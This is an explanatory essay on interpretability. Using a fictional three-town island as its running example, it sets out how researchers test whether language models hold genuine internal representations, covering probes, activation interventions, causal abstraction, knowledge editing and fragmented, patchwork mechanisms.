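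Jerry Fodor's answer was that cows at night activate the state only because horses do. If horses stopped activating it, cows at night would stop too, but horses would still activate it if cows at night stopped. We can try something like this on a neural network by retraining it so that one of the two no longer activates the state, then checking whether the other still does. The result might be unclear, though, because if the state responds to a dark shape with four legs, retraining the network to remove the response to either animal could easily remove the response to both.

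On another approach, the *teleological* account, what a state represents depends on its function. Steve gives the example of a heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump blood because pumping helped our ancestors survive, and a heart that stops pumping is failing at that function. For a model, training plays the role of evolution. If training shaped a state because it was useful for detecting horses, then the state represents horses, and responding to a cow is a malfunction. A tester would therefore have to study the training as well as the trained model.

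One reader objected that training might not favour either description. If no cow at night appeared in the training data, "horse" and "horse or cow at night" would have been equally useful. The reader suggested looking at the effect of future selection, for example whether the state would stop responding to cows after someone pointed out the horns. Another reader doubted that individual parts of a network have such neat functions, since a network could recognise objects perfectly by combining many odd detectors, such as one for "horse or night cow or submarine".

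The teleological account also has a problem specific to language models. Steve notes that a model that says the Earth is flat may still be predicting the next tokens well. If most texts about the island repeat the guidebook's error, training will favour (3,5), and a state that leads the model to repeat that error is doing what training selected it for. Tracking the world can help a model predict text, but that is no reason to expect the correct position when most of the texts are wrong.

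On *structural* accounts, what a state represents depends on how it relates to other states. A state with strong links to saddles, neighing and races has the place in the network that "horse" should have, even if a cow sometimes activates it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that illustrates how much such relations can determine. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 small grids with examples of only some directions, such as north and east, and it could then label the others correctly.

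Structure makes some errors easy to recognise. If a model has 1,000 towns in the right places and one in the wrong place, its map still matches this island far better than any other, so it makes sense to say the model is wrong about one town. Another reply to the dialogue makes a similar point about Santa Claus. A child who thinks Santa is real is mistaken about him, but a child who says Santa lives in deserts, has a venomous stinger and is related to spiders is probably talking about scorpions. With only three towns, however, the match is too loose to show much about which island the model represents. Structure alone also isn't enough to distinguish the island from the identical one described earlier.

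### What the model expects next

The most practical suggestion in the replies is to look at what someone predicts. If they expect to see a horse when they shine a torch on the animal, but they see a cow, they were wrong. If they expect brown fur or black and white patches with a 50% chance of each, "horse or cow at night" may be a good description of what they had in mind.

A tester could do the same with the island by asking what distance a new surveyor will measure from A to C, and what distance the old guidebook gives. A model that answers 5.8 km to both wrongly treats (3,5) as C's real position. A model that answers 5 km for the surveyor and 5.8 km for the guidebook probably has an accurate record of the guidebook's error and a separate way of getting the true distance. This test works only if the state the probe found produces the answers, and the tester would have to change that state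 to find out.

Predictions leave some ambiguity. A language model's immediate predictions are about text, so "5.8 km" might be its prediction of the figure in a surveyor's report. This would matter only for questions where reports and measurements differ, such as what a traveller would find after a surveyor copied the guidebook. Predicting the model's next answer about the island usually doesn't require resolving the ambiguity.

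Philosophers disagree about whether something must be capable of being wrong to count as a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts that Harding, in a 2023 paper on language-processing systems, proposed that it must. Harding argued that if representing the world correctly explains why a system succeeds, representing it incorrectly should explain why it fails. *Representation in large language models* rejects this requirement, arguing that neither correct nor incorrect representation explains anything on its own. Whichever view is right, the proposal requires only that a tester can find the representation wrong.

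The mistake may also be in the probe. Another reply to the dialogue gives the example of a cat detector inside a network that also responds to raccoons. The network may confuse the two, or the method that found the detector may have picked out the wrong thing. Later layers may also correct the confusion. Half of the probe's predictions from Llama-2-7B were more than 758 km out, but this doesn't mean that the model was that wrong about half of the places. If the probe puts Paris in the wrong country and the model says that Paris is in France, the error is more likely to be in the probe, though the model could also have memorised that sentence.

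## Changing a representation to see whether the answers follow

A tester who can read B's position from a model's activations can also overwrite it and ask the same questions again. If the model uses that position to answer, every answer that depends on it should change in a predictable way, and the rest should stay the same. Researchers call this an intervention. Prince and colleagues recommend first stating exactly how the system is supposed to read the information, so that the test has a definite prediction to check.

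### Moving B to the north

Suppose the tester changes the activations to move B from (3,0) to (0,4), without changing the weights or the question. B is now 4 km north of A and 3 km west of C. If the model uses these positions to answer, it should now give 4 km for the distance from A to B and 3 km from B to C, and still give 5 km from A to C. Other answers would point to different explanations.

| A to B | B to C | A to C | Likely explanation |
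|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | The model computes distances from the position she changed |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | The model doesn't use that position, or a later layer restored it from another copy |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | The edit changed one stored distance and nothing else |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | The edit just makes the model more likely to say "4" |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | The edit moved C too, from (3,4) to (0,8) |

The result in the second row can also occur when the model does use the map. If the edit accidentally shifted all three towns by the same amount, every distance would stay the same. The tester can check for this by reading A's and C's positions again.

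Even the first row isn't conclusive, because the new answers are the old ones with two exchanged. An edit that swapped two entries in a table of distances would produce the same answers. Moving B to several places, such as (6,0), removes this doubt. The tester should also ask something unrelated to position, such as how many churches B has, and the answer should be the same as before.

### Editing an Othello board

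To move B, the tester has to know which activations to change and by how much. In the earlier example with two activations, B's activations were (3,3), and a linear probe computed "east" as half their sum and "north" as half their difference. Adding (1,1) therefore moves a town 1 km east, and adding (1,−1) moves it 1 km north. Subtracting 3 × (1,1) and adding 4 × (1,−1) turns (3,3) into (4,−4), which the probe reads as 0 km east and 4 km north.

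Li and colleagues edited their Othello model in this way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the experiment to hearing a crow call out Othello moves and discovering that it has laid out the board in seeds. You rearrange the seeds while the crow is away, and when it returns, it calls a move that is legal only in the new position.

Their probes were nonlinear, so there was no fixed direction to add. They found the change by small steps instead. Training a probe adjusts the probe's weights until its reading matches the board. Here they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations $x$ until its reading $p(x)$ matched a board $B'$ with one disc changed:

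$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

$\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step.

Changing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers also take in information from earlier moves, which the edit had not touched. In one example, the next layer turned the edited disc back to its original colour. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each layer, and after a few layers the change persisted. They got the best results by starting at the fourth of the eight layers.

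The test used 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. For an edited board with $N$ legal moves, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the model's top $N$ predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the new reachable boards. With the edit, the average was 0.12, so at least 88% of these boards had no errors. For unreachable boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

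The unreachable boards also help address the concern, repeated in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself rather than read it from the model's activations. If the activations held only a record of the moves, the edit would have had to change that record. But no sequence of legal moves leads to an unreachable board, so it is hard to see how changing the record could have produced the right predictions.

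Nanda and colleagues later got equally good results by adding a single direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer. Flipping a disc left an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73 without the edit, even though discs never leave the board in real Othello. Edits also worked late in the game, when the model often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board. This order suggests that it may have more than one mechanism for finding legal moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such edits raised the scores of moves they made legal and lowered the scores of moves they made illegal.

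*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) repeated the test in chess. In 5,000 positions, it found a piece the model was about to move and deleted it from the model's internal board. Afterwards, 92% of the model's moves were legal on the altered board. Some put a piece on the square that the deleted piece still occupied in the actual game.

### Swapping activations between two questions

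The tester can copy activations from another input instead of inventing new ones. D lies 4 km north of A, which is where she wants to put B. She asks the model how far D is from C and records its activations. She then asks how far B is from C and, during the computation, replaces only the part of B's activations that is supposed to hold its position with the corresponding part for D. The model should answer 3 km. If she replaced all of B's activations, the model would in effect be answering the question about D, and she would learn nothing about where it stores positions.

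This is an *interchange intervention*. The question being answered is the *base* and the one that supplies the activations is the *source*. Researchers use such swaps to test whether a network works like a known algorithm, for example one that retrieves two positions and computes the distance between them. Let $\tau$ translate the network's states into the values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if, for every input $x$ and every edit $I$,

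$$\tau\big(N_{I}(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

In other words, editing the network $N$ and translating the result gives the same thing as translating first and making the corresponding edit to the algorithm $A$. Agreement is rarely perfect, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that this is ordinary accuracy if base and source are always the same input.

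Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example of how a network can be right on every input and still fail. It has to say whether two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and it computes

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

answering "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8. All four possible inputs get the right answer. Suppose we think that $h_1$ stands for the first input and $h_2$ for the second. We run (0,1) and copy in $h_1$ from (1,1), which should make the answer "true". But the sum is $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, and the network answers "false".

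The network does hold the two inputs separately, but along directions rotated from the $h_1$ and $h_2$ axes. Rotating the pair by 20° in the opposite direction recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly, and every swap then works. Geiger and colleagues' *distributed alignment search* looks for such a rotation automatically. It trains the rotation to make the swaps come out as the algorithm predicts, while leaving the network unchanged.

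A high score has to be compared with a baseline. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes another network for the same task that scored 81.25%, or 26 out of 32 swaps. Only eight of the 32 should change the answer, so swaps that did nothing would still score 75%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this problem by counting only swaps that should change the answer. The tester still needs the results of the other swaps, reported separately, to find out whether her edit changes answers it shouldn't.

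A description of what a network represents can be wrong even if it gets a perfect score on a swap test. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. When they swapped part of the network's internal representation between inputs, the outputs matched, 100% of the time, those of an algorithm with a variable for the relation between the two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal". But they found that this part of the network stored the two words rather than their relation. In another network, which compared pairs of items, they found a representation of whether two items were equal, and they could not break it down into representations of the individual items.

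*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that agreement under edits doesn't show where a network represents each variable. To show that, the tester also has to assign each variable its own part of the network and test that assignment. In the island example, a part of the network that seems to represent the distance from B to C might instead represent the positions of B and C.

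### Removing a coordinate

Another approach is to delete the information and see whether the answers suffer. In *amnesic probing*, researchers train a linear probe, remove the direction it uses from the activations, and train another probe on what is left. They repeat this until no linear probe does better than guessing, then let the model finish its computation. If the probe's direction is $w$, each removal changes the activations $h$ to

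$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

In the island example, $w = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ is the direction for "east". Removing it leaves A's activations at (0,0), moves B's from (3,3) to (0,0), and moves C's from (7,−1) to (4,−4). All three towns now lie on a north–south line. A model that computes with these positions should put B 0 km from A and C 4 km from A, and should still correctly put C 4 km from B. If it keeps answering 3 km and 5 km for the distances from A, it wasn't using the removed coordinate.

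*Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this method to BERT, an early language model, by removing properties such as a word's part of speech and measuring the effect on the model's word predictions. It found that high probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the information.

Removal is a less precise test than moving B. If the number of churches in each town matches its east coordinate, deleting one from the representation may delete the other, and the loss of either could make the answers worse. The tester should at least compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. If the model answers as well as before, it may have another copy of the deleted information elsewhere.

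### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The edits described so far last for a single run. Changing the weights makes the new answer permanent, so a tester can ask about other answers that should change with it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

Their method treats an MLP layer as a store of key-value pairs. The words "Eiffel Tower" produce a key $k$, and a matrix $W$ turns it into a value $Wk$, from which later layers get the city. In simplified form, the edit is

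$$W' = W + \frac{(v' - Wk)\,k^T}{k^T k},$$

which makes $W'k$ equal to $v'$, the value that leads to "Rome". For any other key $q$, the value changes by $(v' - Wk)\,(k^T q)/(k^T k)$. How much another fact changes therefore depends on how similar its key is to the tower's. It doesn't depend on whether the fact follows from the tower's new location.

If the tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy, and a visitor to the Louvre can't walk there in an hour, but the same company still built it. Cohen and colleagues call the further changes that follow from an edit ripple effects. Their *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) presents RippleEdits, a benchmark for testing them, and finds that prominent editing methods often fail to make the related facts consistent with the new one. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024)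 argues, plausibly given the formula above, that unwanted effects come mainly from correlations inside the network, which can differ from the connections people see between facts.

Researchers are still working on this problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites recent work on spreading an edit along chains of logical rules and on predicting ripple effects from the entanglement between a model's representations of different facts.

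If a model's answers about related facts don't change after an edit, that is weak evidence that the model had no connected knowledge before the edit. The edit may have changed one answer the model derives from an internal map without changing the map. The edit may also leave the right answer undetermined. If a tester changes the distance from A to B from 3 km to 4 km and keeps A and C 5 km apart, B could be anywhere from 1 km to 9 km from C. Changing B's position instead would determine its distances from both A and C. Correct changes in the related answers are stronger evidence of connected knowledge, provided that the editing method didn't also train the model on those facts.

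### Places in the sea

An edit can put a network into a state that it never enters on its own. For example, on a circular island with a radius of 5 km, a tester who combines the east coordinate of a town on the eastern tip with the north coordinate of a town on the northern tip gets a point about 7.1 km from the centre, well out to sea.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that mixing coordinates eventually produces states outside the model's usual range, unless the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also examine three common kinds of intervention, including distributed alignment search, and find that all three produce states outside that range.

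This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a path that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues give a small example of a network that answers "yes" when any of three units is active. Ordinary "yes" inputs activate the first or the second. A standard edit adds the difference between the average "yes" state and the average "no" state. This changes the answer for both "no" inputs to "yes", as intended, but for one of them it does so only by activating the third unit, which no ordinary input activates.

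The researchers suggest moving the edited state back to the nearest mixture of natural "yes" states, which removes the effect in their example. That check isn't reliable either, because in the same example the point halfway between the two natural "yes" states activates none of the units, so the network answers "no" there too. A more promising remedy is to train the swap to land close to natural states that have the intended values. In a language model with seven billion weights, this made the edited states more natural without making the swaps less accurate.

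The Othello edits were deliberately unnatural, and many of the boards could never occur in a game. The results are still convincing because the predictions were so specific. An edit that acts through an unrelated path in the model might well turn a "no" into a "yes", but it is much less likely to produce the correct list of legal moves on nearly all of 1,000 boards.

### A position the model never reads

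A swap can also give the predicted answer by connecting two things that the model keeps separate. Suppose a model stores each coastal town's distance east of A in a number $u$, but no later layer uses $u$. The model instead answers questions about distances from A using memorised sentences. Another number, $v$, is always 0 in normal use, but the model would add any nonzero value of $v$ to its answer.

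B has $u = 3$, and another coastal town, E, has $u = 5$. A search for the best way to divide up the activations might end up swapping the sum $u + v$ while holding $u$ fixed. Copying E's sum into B gives $u + v = 5$ with $u$ still 3, so $v$ becomes 2. The model adds 2 to the memorised 3 km and answers 5 km. This is the answer we would expect if the model used $u$, and the same happens for any two towns on that road.

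Makelov and colleagues described illusions of this kind in 2023, in which one direction separates the inputs but has no effect, and the other is dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an edit that uses them isn't necessarily misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recounts this exchange and shows that the second direction needn't be dormant. It proves that, if the inputs separate cleanly enough, a linear map can join a direction that distinguishes them to an unrelated direction that steers the output.

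They tested this with a rule that no competent speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are", as in "The woman next to the counter are". In Pythia-1B, a small language model, they found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb as the rule predicts, but it would be unreasonable to conclude from this that the model follows the rule.

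The danger is greater when the rule is plausible. For example, a model could add 27 and 64 by adding the units, carrying the one and getting 91. If it does, replacing its carry with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a part of Llama-3.1-8B where such swaps worked well. But when they deleted that part, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random parts of the same size left it at 99.1%. The model's accuracy hardly depended on the part that seemed to contain the carry, though the model might have compensated for the loss.

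### When any algorithm fits any network

The problem gets much worse if there is no limit on how complicated the map between the network and the algorithm can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for it. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different activations and that every output is reachable from every layer.

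This is roughly because, if no two inputs share a state, a complicated enough map can itself identify which inputs the network has processed, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap, and produce activations that make the network output that answer. A model with only a table of distances could therefore appear to compute them from coordinates, or by any other method that gives the same answers.

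This also happens in practice. The researchers used sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the milk, and an algorithm that first identifies the giver and then names the other person. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights 100% of the time, even though these models hadn't learned any English, let alone this task.

Simple maps may miss nonlinear representations, while complicated ones can find representations that don't exist. Researchers faced the same dilemma with probes, and it has no agreed solution. Linear maps seem to be a reasonable starting point for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case in which a pretrained large language model represented a causal variable nonlinearly, though researchers had found one in small recurrent networks. However, the results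 on gender and verbs show that linearity alone doesn't make a match trustworthy.

### Restrictions that make the test harder to pass

Testing on new cases is a better way to expose an overfitted map. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, accuracy was low. On the island, the tester should use other towns to learn how to edit positions, then apply the same edit to B. She should also learn the edit from one kind of question and test it on another. There is no particular reason to expect an edit trained only to correct distances from A to also correct the direction from B to C.

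The test is also stronger when the representation is found without using the answers it is supposed to produce. Neither Li and colleagues nor Nanda and colleagues trained their Othello probes to change the model's moves, so the right moves after an edit were a prediction that could have failed. Distributed alignment search trains its map on the same outcomes it reports, so it needs new cases to show that the map has found a representation.

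The same procedure should fail when there is no such representation to find. A tester can check this by running it on a network with random weights, or by trying to match the real model to an absurd algorithm, such as one that computes distances from the number of letters in each town's name. If these controls score as well as the map does, her result is not evidence for the map. Deleting the part of the model she identified as the map should also damage the answers that depend on it much more than deleting random parts does.

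Failing one of these checks doesn't prove that the model lacks the representation. The part of Llama that controlled the carried one was probably spurious, but the model may still represent the carried one in a nonlinear form that the linear map couldn't capture.

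## When a model holds several partial representations

The proposal is to test whether a model has a valid representation of its target, but a network can have several representations that agree on common cases and differ on rare ones. Suppose a model has an accurate map of the island as well as the partial rules, which add up distances along the roads. Both put B 3 km from A. For the distance from A to C, the map gives 5 km and the rules give 7 km.

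A language model scores every possible answer before choosing one, so both representations can contribute. Say the map adds 2 to the score of the answer it supports and the rules add 2.5. For A to B, both amounts go to "3 km". For A to C, "5 km" gets 2 and "7 km" gets 2.5. If we ignore all other answers, the probability of the wrong one is

$$\frac{e^{2.5}}{e^{2}+e^{2.5}} \approx 0.62.$$

The model therefore usually outputs 7 km, although it has a map that gives 5 km. The map is accurate and matches the island's structure, but the model only partly uses it.

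Interventions are also harder to interpret. If a tester moves B to (6,0) on the internal map, "6 km" gets 2 from the map, while "3 km" still gets 2.5 from the rules. The probability of "6 km" rises from about 1% to 38%, but "3 km" remains the most likely answer. If she records only answers, she might conclude that the model ignores the map, so she should record probabilities too. If she can find the rules in the network, she can also remove them and see whether the model now puts C 5 km from A.

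### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models normally contain such mixtures. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by what the model connects.

*Conceptual* understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. The main example is a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input is its name, a description, text in another language or a picture. Only that bridge produces the strongest responses, so the direction doesn't simply detect bridges. When researchers fixed the direction's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction can therefore affect the output, but a test at such an extreme setting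 is weak evidence about its role in ordinary answers.

*State-of-the-world* understanding connects things to facts about them. Some facts are fixed, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, and the model's weights can link the two directly. Others change, such as the state of the board in the Othello experiments. In their own analysis, Beckmann and Queloz found that the directions encoding neighbouring squares lay next to each other and roughly reproduced the grid. They didn't test whether the model uses this layout.

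*Principled* understanding replaces many separate facts with a procedure that generates them. A simple step towards it is the induction head, a mechanism that completes repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text and "Michael" appears again, one attention head has already marked "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael", and a later head finds that mark and copies "Jordan". The mechanism also works on random tokens. Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts. Their full example of principled understanding comes from arithmetic.

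### From stored answers to a rule

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Neel Nanda and others trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, where 55 + 71 is 13 because 126 is 113 more than 13. The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

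The network had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotation. For numbers $a$ and $b$, it scores each possible answer $c$ roughly as

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where the sum runs over five values of $k$. Every term is 1 for the right answer. One value of $k$ wouldn't be enough to pick it out reliably. With $k=1$, 13 scores 1 and 14 scores 0.998. With $k=2$, the scores fall faster on either side of 13, but 69 and 70, halfway round the loop, also score 0.998. Only the right answer scores highly for all five. This one formula covers all 12,769 pairs of numbers.

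To find out how the change happened, the researchers tested the network at different points in training, both without the parts that do the rotation and with only those parts. The network first memorised the training sums, then developed the rotation procedure alongside the stored answers. Finally, *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, removed the stored answers. Accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect only during this last phase.

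For part of its training, the network contained both a general procedure and memorized answers that interfered with it. A tester who looked only at the network's answers to new sums would have missed the procedure.

Modular addition shows that a compact representation can replace stored cases, but not that this usually happens. It is an exceptionally favourable case, since a single exact rule covers a small, closed set of questions.

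### Many mechanisms behind one answer

According to Beckmann and Queloz, large models usually run mechanisms of very different quality in parallel. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of several sports. Separately, the name raises the score of basketball and lowers the others.

The mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers found a circuit that correctly processes an argument's logical form, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override this circuit. For example, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are implausible, such as "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions." This is the island's problem in a real model, where a sound procedure is present but too weak to determine the answer.

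There is some evidence that the two kinds of mechanism are partly separable. Merullo and colleagues looked for weights that matter a lot for a few inputs but little on average. Removing these weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and the ability to answer factual questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions using a supplied text.

The arithmetic study by Nikankin and colleagues is the most detailed account of a task done by many partial rules. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to solve most of the arithmetic problems. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, this neuron and the other relevant ones each add a little to the score of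 the correct answer, 158.

Because the rules overlap, removing one type of rule did limited damage. Accuracy on the sums that rule type applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply to it.

Several crude rules can together give an exact answer. If one rule narrows the result to between 150 and 180, another to between 140 and 160, and a third to numbers ending in 8, only 158 satisfies all three. The problem in Llama3-8B was that the rules were unreliable. Some didn't respond to all the sums they should have covered. The sums the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score.

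The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, so they may have missed a more general pattern. Llama3-8B also reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes it hard to learn the column-by-column method that children use. Models that read one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A model's representation can be fragmented without affecting any of its answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw almost exactly the same skull. Each takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm changed the networks that drew them. The second had the same architecture but started with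 random weights, and the researchers trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to copy the first network's picture.

They then drew a picture of each neuron's activations across all the pixels. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and remained, and there were separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, nothing was symmetrical until the output. They also changed individual weights. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every change just distorted the picture.

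Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network does the same job separately in several places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. A model of the island would be fractured if it stored one position for B for questions about the coast road and another for questions about the inland road. It would be entangled if moving B also changed the number of churches in the town.

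The researchers also looked at directions that don't line up with single neurons, where the trained network might still have represented symmetry, and found the same disorder.

The experiment is good evidence that correct outputs don't guarantee an orderly representation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point formally, showing that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still disagree under intervention. But the comparison is a special case because the evolved network drew the original skull, so an orderly solution had to exist. Many tasks may not have one. The trained network also saw only one skull. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls to see whether symmetry emerges, but they haven't done so.

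Under the proposal, whether a network's representation is valid depends on the scope. Each network's representation is adequate if the scope is the colour of each pixel in this picture, but only the evolved network's has the right structure if the scope includes how the skull would look with a bigger mouth.

### Why patchworks are common

Freeborn's *fractured understanding hypothesis* is that many networks do understand things, on the definition given earlier, but typically through a patchwork of rules that are each reliable only in a limited range of cases. These rules often use variables that don't match the natural ones for the subject, and they may depend on regularities that hold only in the training data.

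A model may end up with a patchwork of partial representations for three reasons. First, large networks are flexible enough to fit the same data in many ways, including with a patchwork. For example, the same architecture can both generalise from real data and memorise random labels. Second, gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may reach a useful shortcut before a general rule. Third, a patchwork is stable once its errors are small, because training then provides little pressure to reorganise it.

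These are good reasons to expect patchworks, but they don't establish how common patchworks are. In three of Freeborn's four worked examples, the network acquires the structure in question: modular addition, the Othello board and the single hole of a doughnut shape. The fourth concerns the orbit of Mars. One system fitted the planet's positions in the sky as curves over time and interpolated well, but it had no representation of an orbit. Another had to express its predictions through an ellipse and found an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. The ellipse was built in, so the example mainly shows how much a system's representation depends on the form imposed on it.

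Freeborn also argues, less convincingly, that many networks compute functions made of flat pieces, so a small change in the input can cross from one piece to another and cause very different behaviour. But the pieces join without gaps, so the network's scores don't jump at a boundary. The network that learned the doughnut shape also computed a function of this kind.

When a model's representation is fragmented, one correct answer is weaker evidence about its other answers. Freeborn borrows a distinction from Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part gives no support to the rest. An internal map isn't monstrous, because a correct distance supports the model's other answers about the same towns. If the model uses a separate rule for each kind of question, the tester has to check each rule.

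Testing a rarely used rule with random questions can take a very large number of them. Suppose one rule handles 1 in 200 of the questions people ask. By the earlier calculation, the tester needs 300 correct answers to questions handled by that rule to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rule is wrong at most 1% of the time. If she draws questions at random, she will need about 60,000. She can use far fewer by working out where the rules are likely to disagree and asking about those cases.

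### Whether fragments rule out understanding

A model with only partial representations could still understand something, unless understanding requires a single unified representation. By that standard, people understand very little. Freeborn points out that a physicist catches a ball without solving Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the Moon. Chess grandmasters rely heavily on recognising patterns and usually think only a few moves ahead, yet most of us would still say they understand chess.

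Beckmann and Queloz agree that people use shortcuts, but think that people, unlike models, can override a shortcut and look for a few principles that explain many cases. They argue that a model doesn't deserve the same trust because its sound procedures are mixed up with shallow ones.

This is a good reason for caution, but the contrast is probably overstated. People find a few principles that explain many cases largely through science, with the help of notes, instruments and critics. Models can also improve on a poor first answer. In Kelly and colleagues' tests of easy questions, a model did much better on the mathematical ones when it reasoned for longer, without any change to its weights.

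The proposal can handle partial representations if we apply its conditions jointly to everything the model uses within a scope. The verdict can then differ between scopes. The table applies this to the model with both a map and road rules, assuming that the model uses only the map to answer questions about direction.

| Scope | Map | Road rules | The model's answers | Does it understand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
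| Distances between neighbouring towns | right | right | right | Yes |
| Distances between all three towns | right | wrong for A to C | wrong 62% of the time for A to C | Only partly |
| Directions between the towns | right | no answer | right | Yes |

The model can therefore be right about the direction from A to C and usually wrong about the distance, even though both places are on its map. Averaging the three results into one score for "the island" would hide this. The first "yes" also doesn't cover roadworks, which can make the road rules give wrong answers, so a claim that includes roadworks needs its own test.

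### More training and larger models

Further training can unify a representation, but nobody knows how often this happens in large models. The clearest evidence still comes from grokking. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on division modulo 97. It learned the training problems within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalise.

Sheppard and colleagues then added a second network, trained to compress and reconstruct the transformer's activations, and penalised the transformer when the reconstruction was poor. The idea is that regular patterns are easier to compress. In the median run with both this penalty and weight decay, the transformer generalised in about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the penalty could make generalisation more than 100 times faster. These figures count only the transformer's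 training steps, not the work of training the second network. They leave the effect on large language models to future work.

Sheppard and colleagues cite earlier cases of grokking without weight decay and produced more of their own, although Freeborn writes that without it the network goes on memorising indefinitely. Pressure towards simplicity evidently helps, but it doesn't have to come from weight decay.

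Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of such a change to a general algorithm for arithmetic during a language model's ordinary training. They examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps. The heuristics it ended up with developed gradually, and at each stage they accounted for an average of 79% of what all its heuristics contributed. This was one fairly small model, so a larger one, or one trained longer on arithmetic, might behave differently.

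Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 three times to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 each time. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. They take this as evidence that the model uses separate procedures for different objects, though a single procedure could also fail if the animal words distorted the numbers it received. GPT-4, a larger model, doesn't make this mistake, but that doesn't settle whether it has one procedure for everything or enough separate ones to cover the usual cases.

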